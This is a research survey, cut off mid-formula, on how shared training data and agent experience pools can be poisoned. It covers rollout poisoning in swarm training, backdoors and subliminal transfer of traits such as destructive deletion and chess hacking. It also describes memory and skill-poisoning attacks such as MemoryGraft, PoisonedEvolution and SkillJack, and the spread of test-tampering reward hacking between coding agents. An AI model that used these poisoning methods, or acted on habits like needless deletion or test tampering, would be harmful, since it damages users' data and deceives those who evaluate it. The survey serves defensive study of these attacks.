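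Switching to horizontal sharing for safety may reduce performance. In *F-TIS*, Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model together without any attacker. Horizontal sharing made the results noticeably worse, mainly for the larger model. They had expected this, since the average then reflects the performance of the whole swarm instead of one model.

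### Four attacks on small models

In the main experiments of *Hail to the Thief*, four nodes trained together for 100 rounds and one was malicious, so 25% of the attempts came from the attacker. Blagoev and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results. For the maths tasks, the nodes trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For the coding task, they trained a version of the same model specialised in code, which had to solve maths problems by writing Python programs. The attacker knew the reference answers and had worked solutions to modify, since many public datasets include them.

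| What the attacker teaches honest models | Sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To open solutions with an irrelevant phrase | Horizontal | Nearly 100% success within 40 rounds |
| To get 5 from 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 | Vertical | About 90% success |
| To use a code library that the attacker could own | Horizontal | Over 50% success |
| To write needlessly long solutions | Vertical | Answer length more than doubled |

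The phrase spread fastest. In the first 15 rounds or so, honest models often got a word or two wrong before they reproduced it exactly. The choice of phrase seems to matter little, since Blagoev and colleagues ran a similar attack with nonsense words at the start of every sentence.

The arithmetic attack did more damage. The attacker writes 2 + 2 = 5 in one line of a solution and leaves the other calculations alone, so the final answer is still correct and earns the full reward. Honest models learned the false sum but, unlike the attacker, carried the 5 into the rest of the calculation. In one published example, a model adds two rides and two rides, gets five, and ends up with 66 tickets instead of 60. Accuracy dropped significantly on held-out questions that involve the sum.

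That failure should have produced a correction, because an honest model that gets the wrong answer earns no reward. Such corrections were probably too rare, since only some of an honest node's own questions involve the sum, while the attacker could supply new examples in every round. The 90% figure leaves out part of the harm, because Blagoev and colleagues counted only answers of 5 as successful attacks, and the models sometimes gave other wrong answers, such as 3.

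The figure for code looks low for a similar reason. A program counted as a failure for the attacker if it imported the library but used none of its functions, or if it called a function that the library didn't have. Importing a Python library runs the code in it, so even such a program could be dangerous. The attacker could also keep the library harmless during training and change it once people were using the model. But this attack was easier to notice than the others, because the honest models' rewards fell significantly during training. Blagoev and colleagues could not firmly explain the drop.

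In the last attack, the attacker submitted correct but very long solutions. They contain no false statement or foreign phrase, but training on them makes a model more expensive to run. This attack was much stronger under horizontal sharing, so vertical sharing isn't always easier to attack. The phrase and code attacks worked about equally well under both arrangements.

### Larger models and withheld answers

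The same attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters. Their success rate passed 50% after 20 rounds, although most took longer to work than on the smaller models. That delay fits the formula, because a better model's unpoisoned attempts succeed more often, which leaves the poisoned attempts a smaller advantage. The code attack reached about the same level as on the smaller models, while the attack on answer length had a much greater effect.

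An operator could also keep the reference answers secret, so that a contributor can't attach poison to a known answer. Blagoev and colleagues tested this with the phrase attack and the length attack. The attacker had a model solve each question several times, took the most common answer as correct, and built the poisoned attempt around it. Both attacks worked as well as they had when the attacker knew the answers. As training improves the model, these guesses should become more reliable.

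These experiments show that the flaw is real, but they provide little evidence about training at full scale. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, the runs lasted 100 rounds, and the mathematics was at school level. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication with larger models. A model that already solves nearly every question would learn little from poisoned attempts, but operators usually look for questions that their models can't yet solve reliably, and poisoned attempts at those questions have the most influence.

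Every node in *Hail to the Thief* also trained on everything the other nodes sent. A SAPO node instead chooses its own mix of outside rollouts, so an attacker's text might reach it less often. The filter in SAPO's controlled experiments removed only outside rollouts with zero advantage, so it wouldn't stop a group that mixes failures with poisoned successes.

*F-TIS*, by the same three researchers and a fourth colleague, doesn't test any attacks, but two of its rules would affect them. The first multiplies the update for each token by the probability that the receiver's model gives the token divided by the probability under the contributor's model, capped at 2. A phrase that the receiver would almost never write gets a weight near zero, which should weaken the phrase attack. But the contributor supplies its own model's probability and could misstate it. The second rule drops outside attempts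 that are very unlike the receiver's own, but only if their advantage is negative. Poisoned attempts are correct, so in a group with mixed results they have a positive advantage and would pass. Both points follow from Blagoev and colleagues' definitions, and an experiment could show otherwise.

It is also unclear whether a poisoned habit would survive later training, though results on a different attack suggest it might. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) split a model with one billion parameters among several machines, one of which was run by an attacker. The attacker altered only the part of the model on that machine, to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The model then answered 94% of unsafe requests that included the trigger word. After further safety training, it still answered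 more than 60% of them if the attacker had made the change gradually, but the training erased the backdoor if the attacker had made the change all at once at the beginning. This attacker changes weights directly and shares no text, so the result is only weak evidence about poisoned rollouts.

These attackers could not use the same method against a model trained in one place on its own attempts. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls such training "essentially robust" to poisoned preference data, because it uses no outside preference labels. It still uses outside questions, though, and in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), poisoned questions alone are enough to plant a backdoor in a model that trains on verifiable rewards.

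### Subliminal learning

All four attacks in *Hail to the Thief* leave something that a careful reader could notice, even if it is only the length of an answer. In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through training text that shows no sign of the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment, which involves a teacher model and a student model:

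1. The teacher gets an instruction to love a certain animal, such as owls or cats.
2. Researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. A program throws out every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The student trains on the remaining lists. It never sees the instruction about the animal.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both the teacher and the student. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a summary of their published paper, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Code written by the teacher also passed on the preference. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had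 removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. For example, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The usual explanation is that the preference slightly shifts which numbers the teacher writes, in a way that depends on how that network's weights connect numbers and owls. A student with the same weights can reproduce the shift by changing in the same way as the teacher, which also gives it the preference. A different network can learn to write the same numbers by changing in some other way. In support of this explanation, Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

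*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights. More recent experiments contradict this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models whose developers had varied one ingredient at a time, such as the starting weights or the order of the training data. They trained many students on number lists and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

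| What teacher and student have in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Architecture and data, but neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore cross between different models, but it is far stronger within one. Most of these students had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the students' general use of language. The signal can be simple. In three Pythia models, lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number, in random order, kept 40% to 92% of the effect, while in OLMo models they kept 5% to 36%.

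Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Many experiments use LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artefact of LoRA. They found that it rose and then fell as they enlarged the set of additional weights, and that it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when training and evaluation used the same system prompt. Without the prompt in evaluation, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

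Tang and colleagues, however, observed it when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, so both results may be right for the models they tested. It is not yet known whether it would also occur in a swarm that trains all the weights of a larger model.

### From favourite animals to unsafe habits

Later work used the same method to pass on more serious traits than a love of owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher that cheated at a chess task, where an agent could win only by hacking the game. A student trained on the teacher's number lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with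 a female name and none with a male name, although its training data contained no names or French.

In the chess experiment, the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. That is more information than nodes in a system like SAPO receive, because they exchange only text. But a different skill transferred through text alone. A student trained on ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters improved its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

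Changing the wording or the subject of the text doesn't reliably prevent the effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), preferences passed through faithful paraphrases. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) ran the experiment closest to a pool of experience records. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to delete things readily, then had it write 400 logs of safe tasks such as reading files and listing directories. They filtered out every log that named a destructive tool or contained one of 25 deletion-related patterns, and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. They then gave this copy 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious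 file, where it could delete the item or do something reversible.

The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a second test, where the agent could look around before acting and its actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Part of the increase in the first test came from distillation in general, since a comparison student whose teacher preferred reversible actions also changed. This general effect disappeared when agents could investigate first, but the effect of the teacher's habit remained.

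The results varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the first test. The logs also had some connection to deletion, because the prompts listed destructive tools, though no log used them. Even so, an inspector would have found only routine work on safe tasks in the logs, and auditing them with a language model did not prevent the transfer.

Misalignment can pass from teacher to student even when the student writes all the training text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to each token the student wrote. The student still became misaligned, and more strongly than when it trained on the teacher's text. Training on good examples from almost any single topic and type of task restored alignment, which is a fairly easy remedy once an operator has found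 out that something is wrong.

### Nodes that start from the same model

Subliminal learning is strongest between models that start out identical, as those in the swarm in SAPO's main experiment do. An attacker in such a swarm might spread an unwanted trait by training a copy of the common model to have it and then sharing that copy's ordinary correct solutions, without inserting anything into them. An honest contributor whose model had picked up a trait by accident could spread it the same way, in which case the records would be contaminated rather than poisoned.

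No published experiment seems to have tested this in a swarm with program-checked rewards, and the results above don't carry over directly. In most of them, the student imitated all the text the researchers gave it. GRPO trains the model toward some attempts and away from others, and the advantages in a group always add to zero. If a trait leaves the same faint pattern in a contributor's right and wrong attempts, its effects on the weights should roughly cancel.

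Whether training reinforces the mark then depends on how the nodes share. Under vertical sharing, one contributor writes the whole group, so training would reinforce the mark only if it were stronger in the correct attempts than in the wrong ones. Under horizontal sharing, a contributor whose attempts succeed more often than the others' has a positive total advantage, so training would reinforce its mark along with its solutions. Horizontal sharing could therefore be riskier for hidden traits, although it gives an attacker less control over visible ones. This reasoning is based only on the formula.

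*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) supports the first part of this with a related experiment. Kim and Choi used GRPO to train small models on lists of invented words or numbers that the models wrote themselves. A judge model with a favourite animal scored the lists. By their analysis, the trained model picks up the preference to the extent that the judge gives high scores to lists that happen to move it towards that animal. They established such a transfer in 17 of 48 experiments, and the effects were small. A transfer score of 0.035, which they give for scale, corresponds to a change of only about 7% in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. Judges from a different model family had no detectable effect of this kind. A program that compares final answers has no preferences to pass on, so this route matters only where a judge model helps to set the reward.

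*F-TIS* notes that nodes that start out identical but exchange only text also diverge, because of small rounding differences in their calculations. That probably offers little protection, because Dang and colleagues' teacher and student had diverged through separate training and the habit still passed between them.

Mixing different models in a swarm should help more, but it wouldn't rule out the effect. When Dang and colleagues paired Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, destructive choices still rose by 13.0 or 14.8 percentage points, depending on which model was the teacher. In an open swarm, an attacker could also find out which model most participants use and train a copy of it.

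## Poisoned records that become examples, rules and skills

Poisoned records can change what an agent does even if its weights stay the same. The agent may retrieve a planted record and imitate it, or a system may turn the attacker's records into a rule or skill.

### MemoryGraft: planting false successes

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) plants false records of success to exploit agents' tendency to copy the successes they retrieve. A planted record only has to resemble a task that somebody will ask for later.

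The experiment tested DataInterpreter, an agent in the MetaGPT framework that analyses data by writing and running code, with GPT-4o as its model. The attacker can't write to the agent's memory but can supply a document that the agent reads while working, such as the notes that come with a software project. In the experiment, the notes included code. When the agent ran it, the code created a store of 110 records for later sessions to load. A hundred described sound ways to clean, analyse and report data. The other ten recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation or uploading data to an outside server, and were labelled as validated and safe.

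For each new request, the agent searched this store twice, once for shared words and once for similar meaning. It kept up to three records from each search, so a poisoned record had two chances to be retrieved. Over twelve routine requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up 9.1% of the store.

The share would probably be lower in ordinary use. Srivastava and He wrote by hand both the twelve requests and the records meant to match such requests. The attacker's notes also supplied the hundred sound records, so the planted ones were never tested against the thousands that a busy agent might have collected itself. The attack as tested also needs an agent that runs code it finds in documentation, though a contributor to an open pool could submit the records directly.

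A more serious gap is that the 47.9% measures only retrieval. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but their results don't show whether it acted on the records it retrieved. Other experiments suggest that agents often do. In *Hidden in Memory*, a poisoned memory that was relevant to the task affected the agent's behaviour in 60% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% with Gemini 3.1. When the request had little to do with the planted memory, attacks that depended on a separate memory manager to retrieve it succeeded at most 5% of the time. The planted memories resembled user preferences or workflow requirements more than logs of finished tasks, so the rates could differ when agents copy records of past successes.

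*MemPoison* tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories moved the answer to the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Memories from other agents or tools did this more often than memories from a user's own messages, which is a concern for shared memory pools. All five memory systems in *MemoryDojo* were susceptible, but the effects on later behaviour varied substantially between them.

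High success rates in this field should be read with some caution. MINJA, an attack that plants malicious records through ordinary queries, reportedly got its records into memory over 95% of the time and succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that those tests largely used idealised or controlled settings.

### How SkillClaw and Trace2Skill write skills

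A planted example can do harm only when a search retrieves it. If a system turns it into a skill, the skill can reach agents whose searches would never have found the original record. SkillClaw and Trace2Skill, which both turn records into skills, became the main targets of later attacks.

In SkillClaw, many users' agents upload complete sessions, including tool calls and error messages, and the system groups the sessions by the skill used. Ma and colleagues compare this to a natural experiment, because the skill stays the same while users, tasks and environments vary. The successes and failures in each group therefore show where the skill works and where it fails. A language model called the evolver reads each group and can refine the skill, create a new one or change nothing. It tries to preserve what the successful sessions have in common and correct what caused the failures.

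At night, the system tests each proposed change on that day's tasks and deploys it to all users only if it does better than the current version. In a six-day simulation with eight users, scores on search tasks rose from 22.7% to 34.6%.

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a batch of records made by a single agent. It sends successes and failures to different analysts, which are separate runs of the same model. A success analyst looks for behaviour worth reusing, while an error analyst looks for the cause of a failure and can test a fix before proposing it. Each analyst reads one record and suggests an edit to the skill. The model then merges the edits in stages, with instructions to prefer edits that recur and drop those that appear only once.

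Skills learned from records can improve performance greatly. On a set of questions about tables, a 122-billion-parameter model scored 81.4% with a skill that a 35-billion-parameter model had distilled from its own failures, compared with 23.7% with a skill that the larger model had written without any records to learn from.

The merging step favours edits that recur. Ni and colleagues explain that each edit comes from a different record, so an edit that recurs probably reflects something about the task rather than an accident in one session. This reasoning holds only if the records are independent, and a contributor who supplies several of them can make almost any pattern recur.

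### PoisonedEvolution: getting a behaviour credited

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, used this weakness in an attack called PoisonedEvolution. Their attacker is an ordinary contributor who can read the skill under attack and add a limited number of records. The attacker can't see anyone else's records or the evolver's instructions, and can't edit the skill. For the attack to work, three conditions must hold:

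- **Inclusion:** The records pass any filter and reach the evolver.
- **Attribution:** The evolver credits the attacker's behaviour as a reusable reason for success, or blames its absence for a failure.
- **Realisation:** The behaviour survives summarising and merging, and appears in the written skill.

Chen and colleagues consider attribution the distinctive bottleneck, because an evolver can reasonably dismiss an odd step as noise, one user's habit or unsafe advice. Inclusion is fairly easy in a system that invites contributions, and writing down a lesson it has accepted is the evolver's ordinary job. MemoryGraft avoids the attribution problem because nothing between the search and the prompt checks why the earlier attempt succeeded.

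To test attribution, the researchers varied how the records presented the same harmful behaviour. The behaviour reached the skill in 8 of 25 trials when it appeared at a single point in otherwise clean evidence, in 11 when it appeared in fragments across several records, and in all 25 when the records presented it as the reason the task had succeeded.

Chen and colleagues also varied how the behaviour was worded and where it appeared. A broad reporting instruction reached the skill in 18 of 25 trials, and one adapted to spreadsheet work reached it in all 25, but a version placed in a side communication never did. They treat this as a test of realisation, but the side communication could also have failed because of attribution, since an evolver may not see it as part of the task. They didn't vary inclusion, so the experiments show that attribution matters but don't establish that it is the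 hardest of the three.

Attribution is much easier when a pattern recurs. A single strange record could be an accident, but several that agree look like the experience these systems are supposed to collect. Chen and colleagues varied the number of poisoned records and the batch size, using one representative model as the evolver.

| Attacker's records | Records in the batch | Attacker's share | Trials in which the behaviour reached the skill |
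|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The attack succeeded in 20% of trials with one poisoned record in thirty and in 88% with three in a hundred, although the poisoned share was nearly the same. The number of agreeing records therefore seems to matter more than their share of the batch. This is plausible because most clean records have nothing to do with the planted behaviour and so don't count against it. An operator therefore can't rely on a large pool to cancel the effect of a few poisoned records, at least in pools of up to a hundred, although dilution did greatly weaken OEP.

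### 546 of 600 trials, and what they measure

The main experiment put three attacker records in a batch of thirty and tested six models as the evolver. The planted behaviours covered four kinds of harm. The planted behaviour reached the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%) with SkillClaw and in 369 of 600 (61.5%) with Trace2Skill.

| Planted behaviour | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an outsider | 137 of 150 | 101 of 150 |
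| Deleting source files | 139 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Installing software from a different source | 124 of 150 | 116 of 150 |
| Switching off safety checks | 146 of 150 | 28 of 150 |

Disabling safety checks was the easiest behaviour to plant in SkillClaw and by far the hardest in Trace2Skill. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by how Trace2Skill attributes failures to causes. The attacker's records there were failures, so the error analyst looked for something that would have fixed them. Adding a preparation step can look like a fix, but disabling a safety check usually doesn't. In SkillClaw, the same behaviour could pass as workflow advice.

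The attack's success also depended on the evolver. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger of two Qwen3.5 models wrote the behaviour into the skill in all 100 of their trials, and GPT-5.4 in 70. GPT-5.4 added the change of software source in only 7 of 25 trials. When SkillClaw had no existing skill to refine and had to create one, the attack still worked in 490 of 600 trials with four models.

Since the attack succeeds only when all three conditions hold, each condition must have held at least as often as the attack succeeded. Attribution must therefore have worked in at least 91% of the SkillClaw trials. It rarely stopped this attacker, though it may be a bottleneck for a clumsy one.

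For safety, the researchers used inert payloads. For example, the deletion applied only to a temporary folder, and the substitute software source was an address on the agent's own machine. An evolver may accept harmless instructions like these more readily than dangerous ones, so the measured rates could be too high for truly dangerous behaviour.

The team also switched off two optional quality checks in SkillClaw, one that judges sessions and one that tries out a changed skill before release. Ma and colleagues call the second check, validation, a critical component of their design. It might not have stopped the attack, since it compares task performance and stability and doesn't test whether each instruction is safe. On a hundred spreadsheet tasks, a poisoned skill still helped a little, with 20.0% fully solved compared with 18.0% without any skill. But validation would compare the poisoned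 skill with the current one, and Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison. Validation also runs candidate skills with real tools in users' idle environments, so a harmful instruction could take effect during the test.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the behaviour appeared in the text of the new skill, but did not test whether an agent would carry it out. An agent might not load the skill for its task, or might load it and ignore the instruction.

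In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how much can go wrong after the skill is written. They divide an attack into four stages: the evolver writes the rule (induction), the agent loads the skill containing it (activation), the agent obeys the rule (following), and obeying it produces the intended result (effect). Their attacker submits only tasks with reference answers, and the victim's own agent produces the records by working on those tasks. Noor and Jiang describe a similar attack, TBA, which also steers skill learning through queries alone.

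In a preliminary experiment, Lin and colleagues used an attack that revised its tasks after each round based on whether the whole attack had worked. Its success rate averaged 28.8% across eight combinations of learning system and benchmark, and was zero in three of them. In one series of rounds, a revision raised the rate at which the evolver wrote the rule from 40% to 80%, but the agent then stopped loading the skill that contained the rule. In another, the evolver wrote the rule every time by the fourth round, but the attack never succeeded.

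Those results come from another attack on mostly different systems, so we can't use them to convert Chen and colleagues' 91% into a rate of actual harm. They do show that the two rates can differ greatly. An attacker can also narrow the difference somewhat. Lin and colleagues' second attack, BadEvolve, identifies which stage failed before revising the tasks, and they report that it substantially outperforms the simpler version.

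### SkillPoison: true successes with explanations attached

PoisonedEvolution still needs a harmful instruction to appear in the records, where an evolver might recognise it. SkillPoison, published in October 2026, avoids this by using only genuine, verified successes.

Some tasks require a program to renumber a table's rows after filtering it, and records of those tasks correctly include that step. In one example, a system turned such records into a skill with the instruction to renumber rows after any filtering, grouping or selection. When a later task required the original row numbers, the agent's program ran without an error but returned the wrong table.

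Zhang and colleagues selected successful records in which the chosen behaviour occurred naturally and affected the output. They added notes to each record, crediting the behaviour with the success and describing what would have changed without it. They drew the records from several categories of task so that the behaviour would look generally useful.

They tested the attack with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Trace2Skill and on AutoSkill, which retrieves skills when they seem relevant. An attack counted as successful on a question only if the model answered correctly without the attack, answered wrongly with it, and showed signs of using the planted behaviour.

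| Task | AutoSkill | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 73.68% | 71.05% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 17.86% | 95.71% |
| Writing data-analysis code | 30.56% | 36.64% |

The paper's headline figure of 95.71% is therefore the highest of six results. In that case, the planted rule treated two sentences as paraphrases if they contained the same words, so "the dog bit the man" would match "the man bit the dog". The model's accuracy fell from 78.57% to 3.81%. When the researchers repeated this test with GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 17.24% of questions.

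Much of the attack's effect came from the attached notes. On the sentence-inference task with AutoSkill, the full attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 24%. Accuracy was 96% without the notes, and also 96% when the researchers kept the notes but didn't organise the records across categories. A biased selection of genuine records was often enough on its own to mislead a model in MemForm, but it wasn't in this SkillPoison test, so a system that ignored a contributor's explanations might block much of the attack. Removing the notes had much less effect for code, where accuracy rose only from 44.05% to 45.24%.

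The attacker in SkillPoison also had more control than the one in PoisonedEvolution. SkillPoison's attacker chose all fifteen records from which the system formed the skill, while PoisonedEvolution's supplied three among twenty-seven clean ones. The number of records mattered here too, as the 95.71% result fell to 23.50% with five records instead of fifteen.

In a small pilot, Zhang and colleagues tried PoisonedEvolution eighteen times and never got the complete target behaviour into a skill. Nine of those attempts were on Trace2Skill, which rejected the behaviour every time, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 61.5% for Trace2Skill. Zhang and colleagues used their own adaptation of the attack and a different set of tasks, which may explain the difference. In their main experiments, an adapted PoisonedEvolution reached 93.55% on paraphrases with Trace2Skill. The pilot is better evidence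 that these attacks are sensitive to the chosen behaviour and set-up than that PoisonedEvolution doesn't work.

### SkillJack: from suspicious records to ordinary-looking skills

In *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Tencent's Zhuque Lab studied what happens to the visible signs of an attack when a system turns a record into a skill. The researchers wrote 65 poisoned records that present a harmful action as a routine function. One describes sending a user's data to an outside address as a backup. They gave the records to two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill. DeepSeek-V4-Flash extracted the skills and also acted as the judge, inspecting both the records and the skills.

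The judge flagged 98.5% of the raw records but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX derived from them. Ying and colleagues call this effect "whitewashing". With Anything2Skill, the flagged share fell from 100% to 44.4%.

The two percentages for SkillX aren't directly comparable, because one counts records and the other counts skills, and the 65 records produced 264 skills. A harmful record can yield several harmless skills, such as one that only lists the songs in a user's library, and a judge would be right to pass those. The judge flagged 11.4% of the skills, or about 30. If each came from a different record, the judge flagged at least one skill from nearly half the records. Detection probably does fall, but the drop for whole attacks may be smaller than the difference between the two percentages.

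Harmless-looking names and documentation partly explain why the judge misses harmful skills. In a sample of 30 skills from SkillX, the judge flagged 36.7% when it was given only their content and 10.0% when it was also given their names and documentation.

The systems also differed in how much they let through. SkillX produced skills from essentially every record, including 65 comparison records with openly malicious wording. Anything2Skill produced none from the openly malicious records and used 41.5% of the disguised ones. It formed skills from just 7 of the 65 disguised records in another mode, which treats only the user's messages as evidence and ignores the agent's actions. Most of the harm was in those actions, so this mode excluded it without having to detect it. Ignoring the agent's actions would also discard a lot of useful experience.

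Ying and colleagues then deleted the source records. The attack had succeeded through the skills on ten of 25 tasks, and it succeeded on eight after the deletion, so they report that 80% of the attacks persisted. It would be surprising if the deletion had removed the skills, because the system stores them separately from the records. The small drop may reflect variation in which skills the agent selected. With the poisoned records directly in its prompt, the agent had triggered the attack on 17 of the 25 tasks, so turning the records into skills made the attack less effective but longer-lasting.

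In these tests, success means that the agent selected a skill that the judge and a list of suspicious patterns together classed as harmful. Taken literally, this definition counts only skills that the detectors recognise, so the 80% doesn't include harmful skills they miss. In a separate test with a larger SkillX library, the agent chose a skill classed as harmful on 56.2% of 32 tasks designed for the attack and on 20.0% of 15 ordinary tasks. But 305 of the 356 skills in that library came from the poisoned or openly malicious records, which would be an unusually high proportion in a real library. Nobody ran the resulting actions against live services. In the check that came closest to doing so, the model wrote code with dangerous patterns for three of four poisoned tasks.

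### Imitation and promotion compared

An attacker who relies on agents imitating a record needs fewer things to go right, because one record can be enough if it closely resembles a future task. However, the record affects only tasks for which the search retrieves it, and it stops working once the operator deletes it, unless an agent has already learned from it.

To get a behaviour promoted to a rule or skill, an attacker usually needs several records that agree and a plausible reason to credit the behaviour. SkillClaw then distributes the resulting skill to every user's agent, including agents whose tasks are nothing like the attacker's. Someone with permission to edit a shared workflow directly would not need to plant records.

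| Attack | What the attacker supplied | What a reader of the records could notice | What a reader of the skill could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryGraft | Ten false successes in a store of 110 | An unsafe shortcut labelled as validated | No skill involved |
| PoisonedEvolution | Three records in a batch of thirty | The same unusual requirement in several tasks | A harmful instruction among useful ones |
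| SkillPoison | Fifteen true successes with notes | Notes that keep crediting one behaviour | A general rule that lacks a condition |
| SkillJack | 65 records with disguised actions | The harmful action, in almost every record | An ordinary name and description, with the action underneath |

In MemoryGraft, the agent copies the same text that a reader would inspect, so someone who knows data analysis could open one of the ten planted records and see that skipping validation is bad advice. But they would first have to find the record among the others, and its label may discourage a hurried reader from checking it.

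When records are promoted to a skill, the instruction is separated from the evidence for it. Someone who reads only a PoisonedEvolution skill may see that it switches off a safety check, but can't tell whether forty users needed that or one contributor asked for it three times. They could find out from the records if those included the contributors' identities. Chen and colleagues propose a gate that requires support from several independent users before promotion.

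SkillPoison is harder to notice in either place. Every solution in its records is correct, and the rule about renumbering rows is sensible for many tasks. To spot the fault, a reader has to think of a task where the original row numbers matter.

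## How a bad lesson spreads and outlasts its source

Suppose a support desk agent has learned from a forged log to merge tickets without comparing the accounts. The next day it merges two tickets that way, nobody complains before the session ends, and the system adds a log of the merge to the pool. The new log is an authentic record of a real merge, and the contributor isn't trying to mislead anyone. Another agent retrieves the log, merges tickets the same way and contributes its own log.

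An agent working alone can spoil only its own tasks, but this loop lets an attacker in a network supply one record and leave, because honest receivers produce the next ones. Blocking the attacker's account leaves those later records in the pool, where they look like independent confirmation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, three agreeing records were far more likely than one to get a harmful behaviour into a skill. An attacker who can plant only one record might therefore succeed once two receivers have repeated the behaviour, and a rule requiring support from several independent users wouldn't stop the attack. Nobody seems to have tested this.

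Unintentional mistakes can spread the same way. Something similar may explain the swings in SAPO's reward when models relied heavily on one another's rollouts, although the experiment didn't establish the cause.

### When a lesson grows and when it dies out

Whether the loop matters depends mostly on R, the average number of further agents that pick up the bad lesson from each agent that has it. If one agent has the lesson at the start, about R agents pick it up in the first round, R² in the second, and Rⁿ in round n.

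| R | Newly affected in round 10 | Total after ten rounds, with the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,047 |

If R is below 1, the average number of affected agents never exceeds 1/(1 − R), which is 2 for R = 0.5 and 10 for R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the lesson keeps spreading until few unaffected agents remain. These results describe the average case, so even at R = 2 the first agent may affect nobody.

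R is the number of agents that come across an affected agent's records, multiplied by the chance p that each of them adopts the lesson. With p at 5%, records that reach 10 agents give an R of 0.5, and records that reach 40 give an R of 2. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent condition that exponential spread requires each agent to meet more than 1/p others. A shared pool can easily satisfy this condition, since searches can return the same record to hundreds of agents. A low adoption rate therefore protects a small team better than a large open pool.

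In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) derived a version of R for coding agents and measured it. They started with an agent that had learned during training to cheat by tampering with the program that runs the tests. They showed some of its passing solutions to a clean agent, which then wrote solutions to other tasks. The clean agent's passing solutions went to a third agent, and so on for six steps. The original cheating agent took part only in the first step.

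Suppose a small share x of the solutions in circulation are cheats, and each agent sees k of them before it starts work. It sees a cheat with a probability of about kx. Let θ be the chance that it cheats after seeing exactly one, and u the chance that it passes without cheating after seeing none. Only passing solutions go on to the next agent, so the share of cheats in the next round is about kxθ/u. The share grows at each step by the factor

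R = kθ/u

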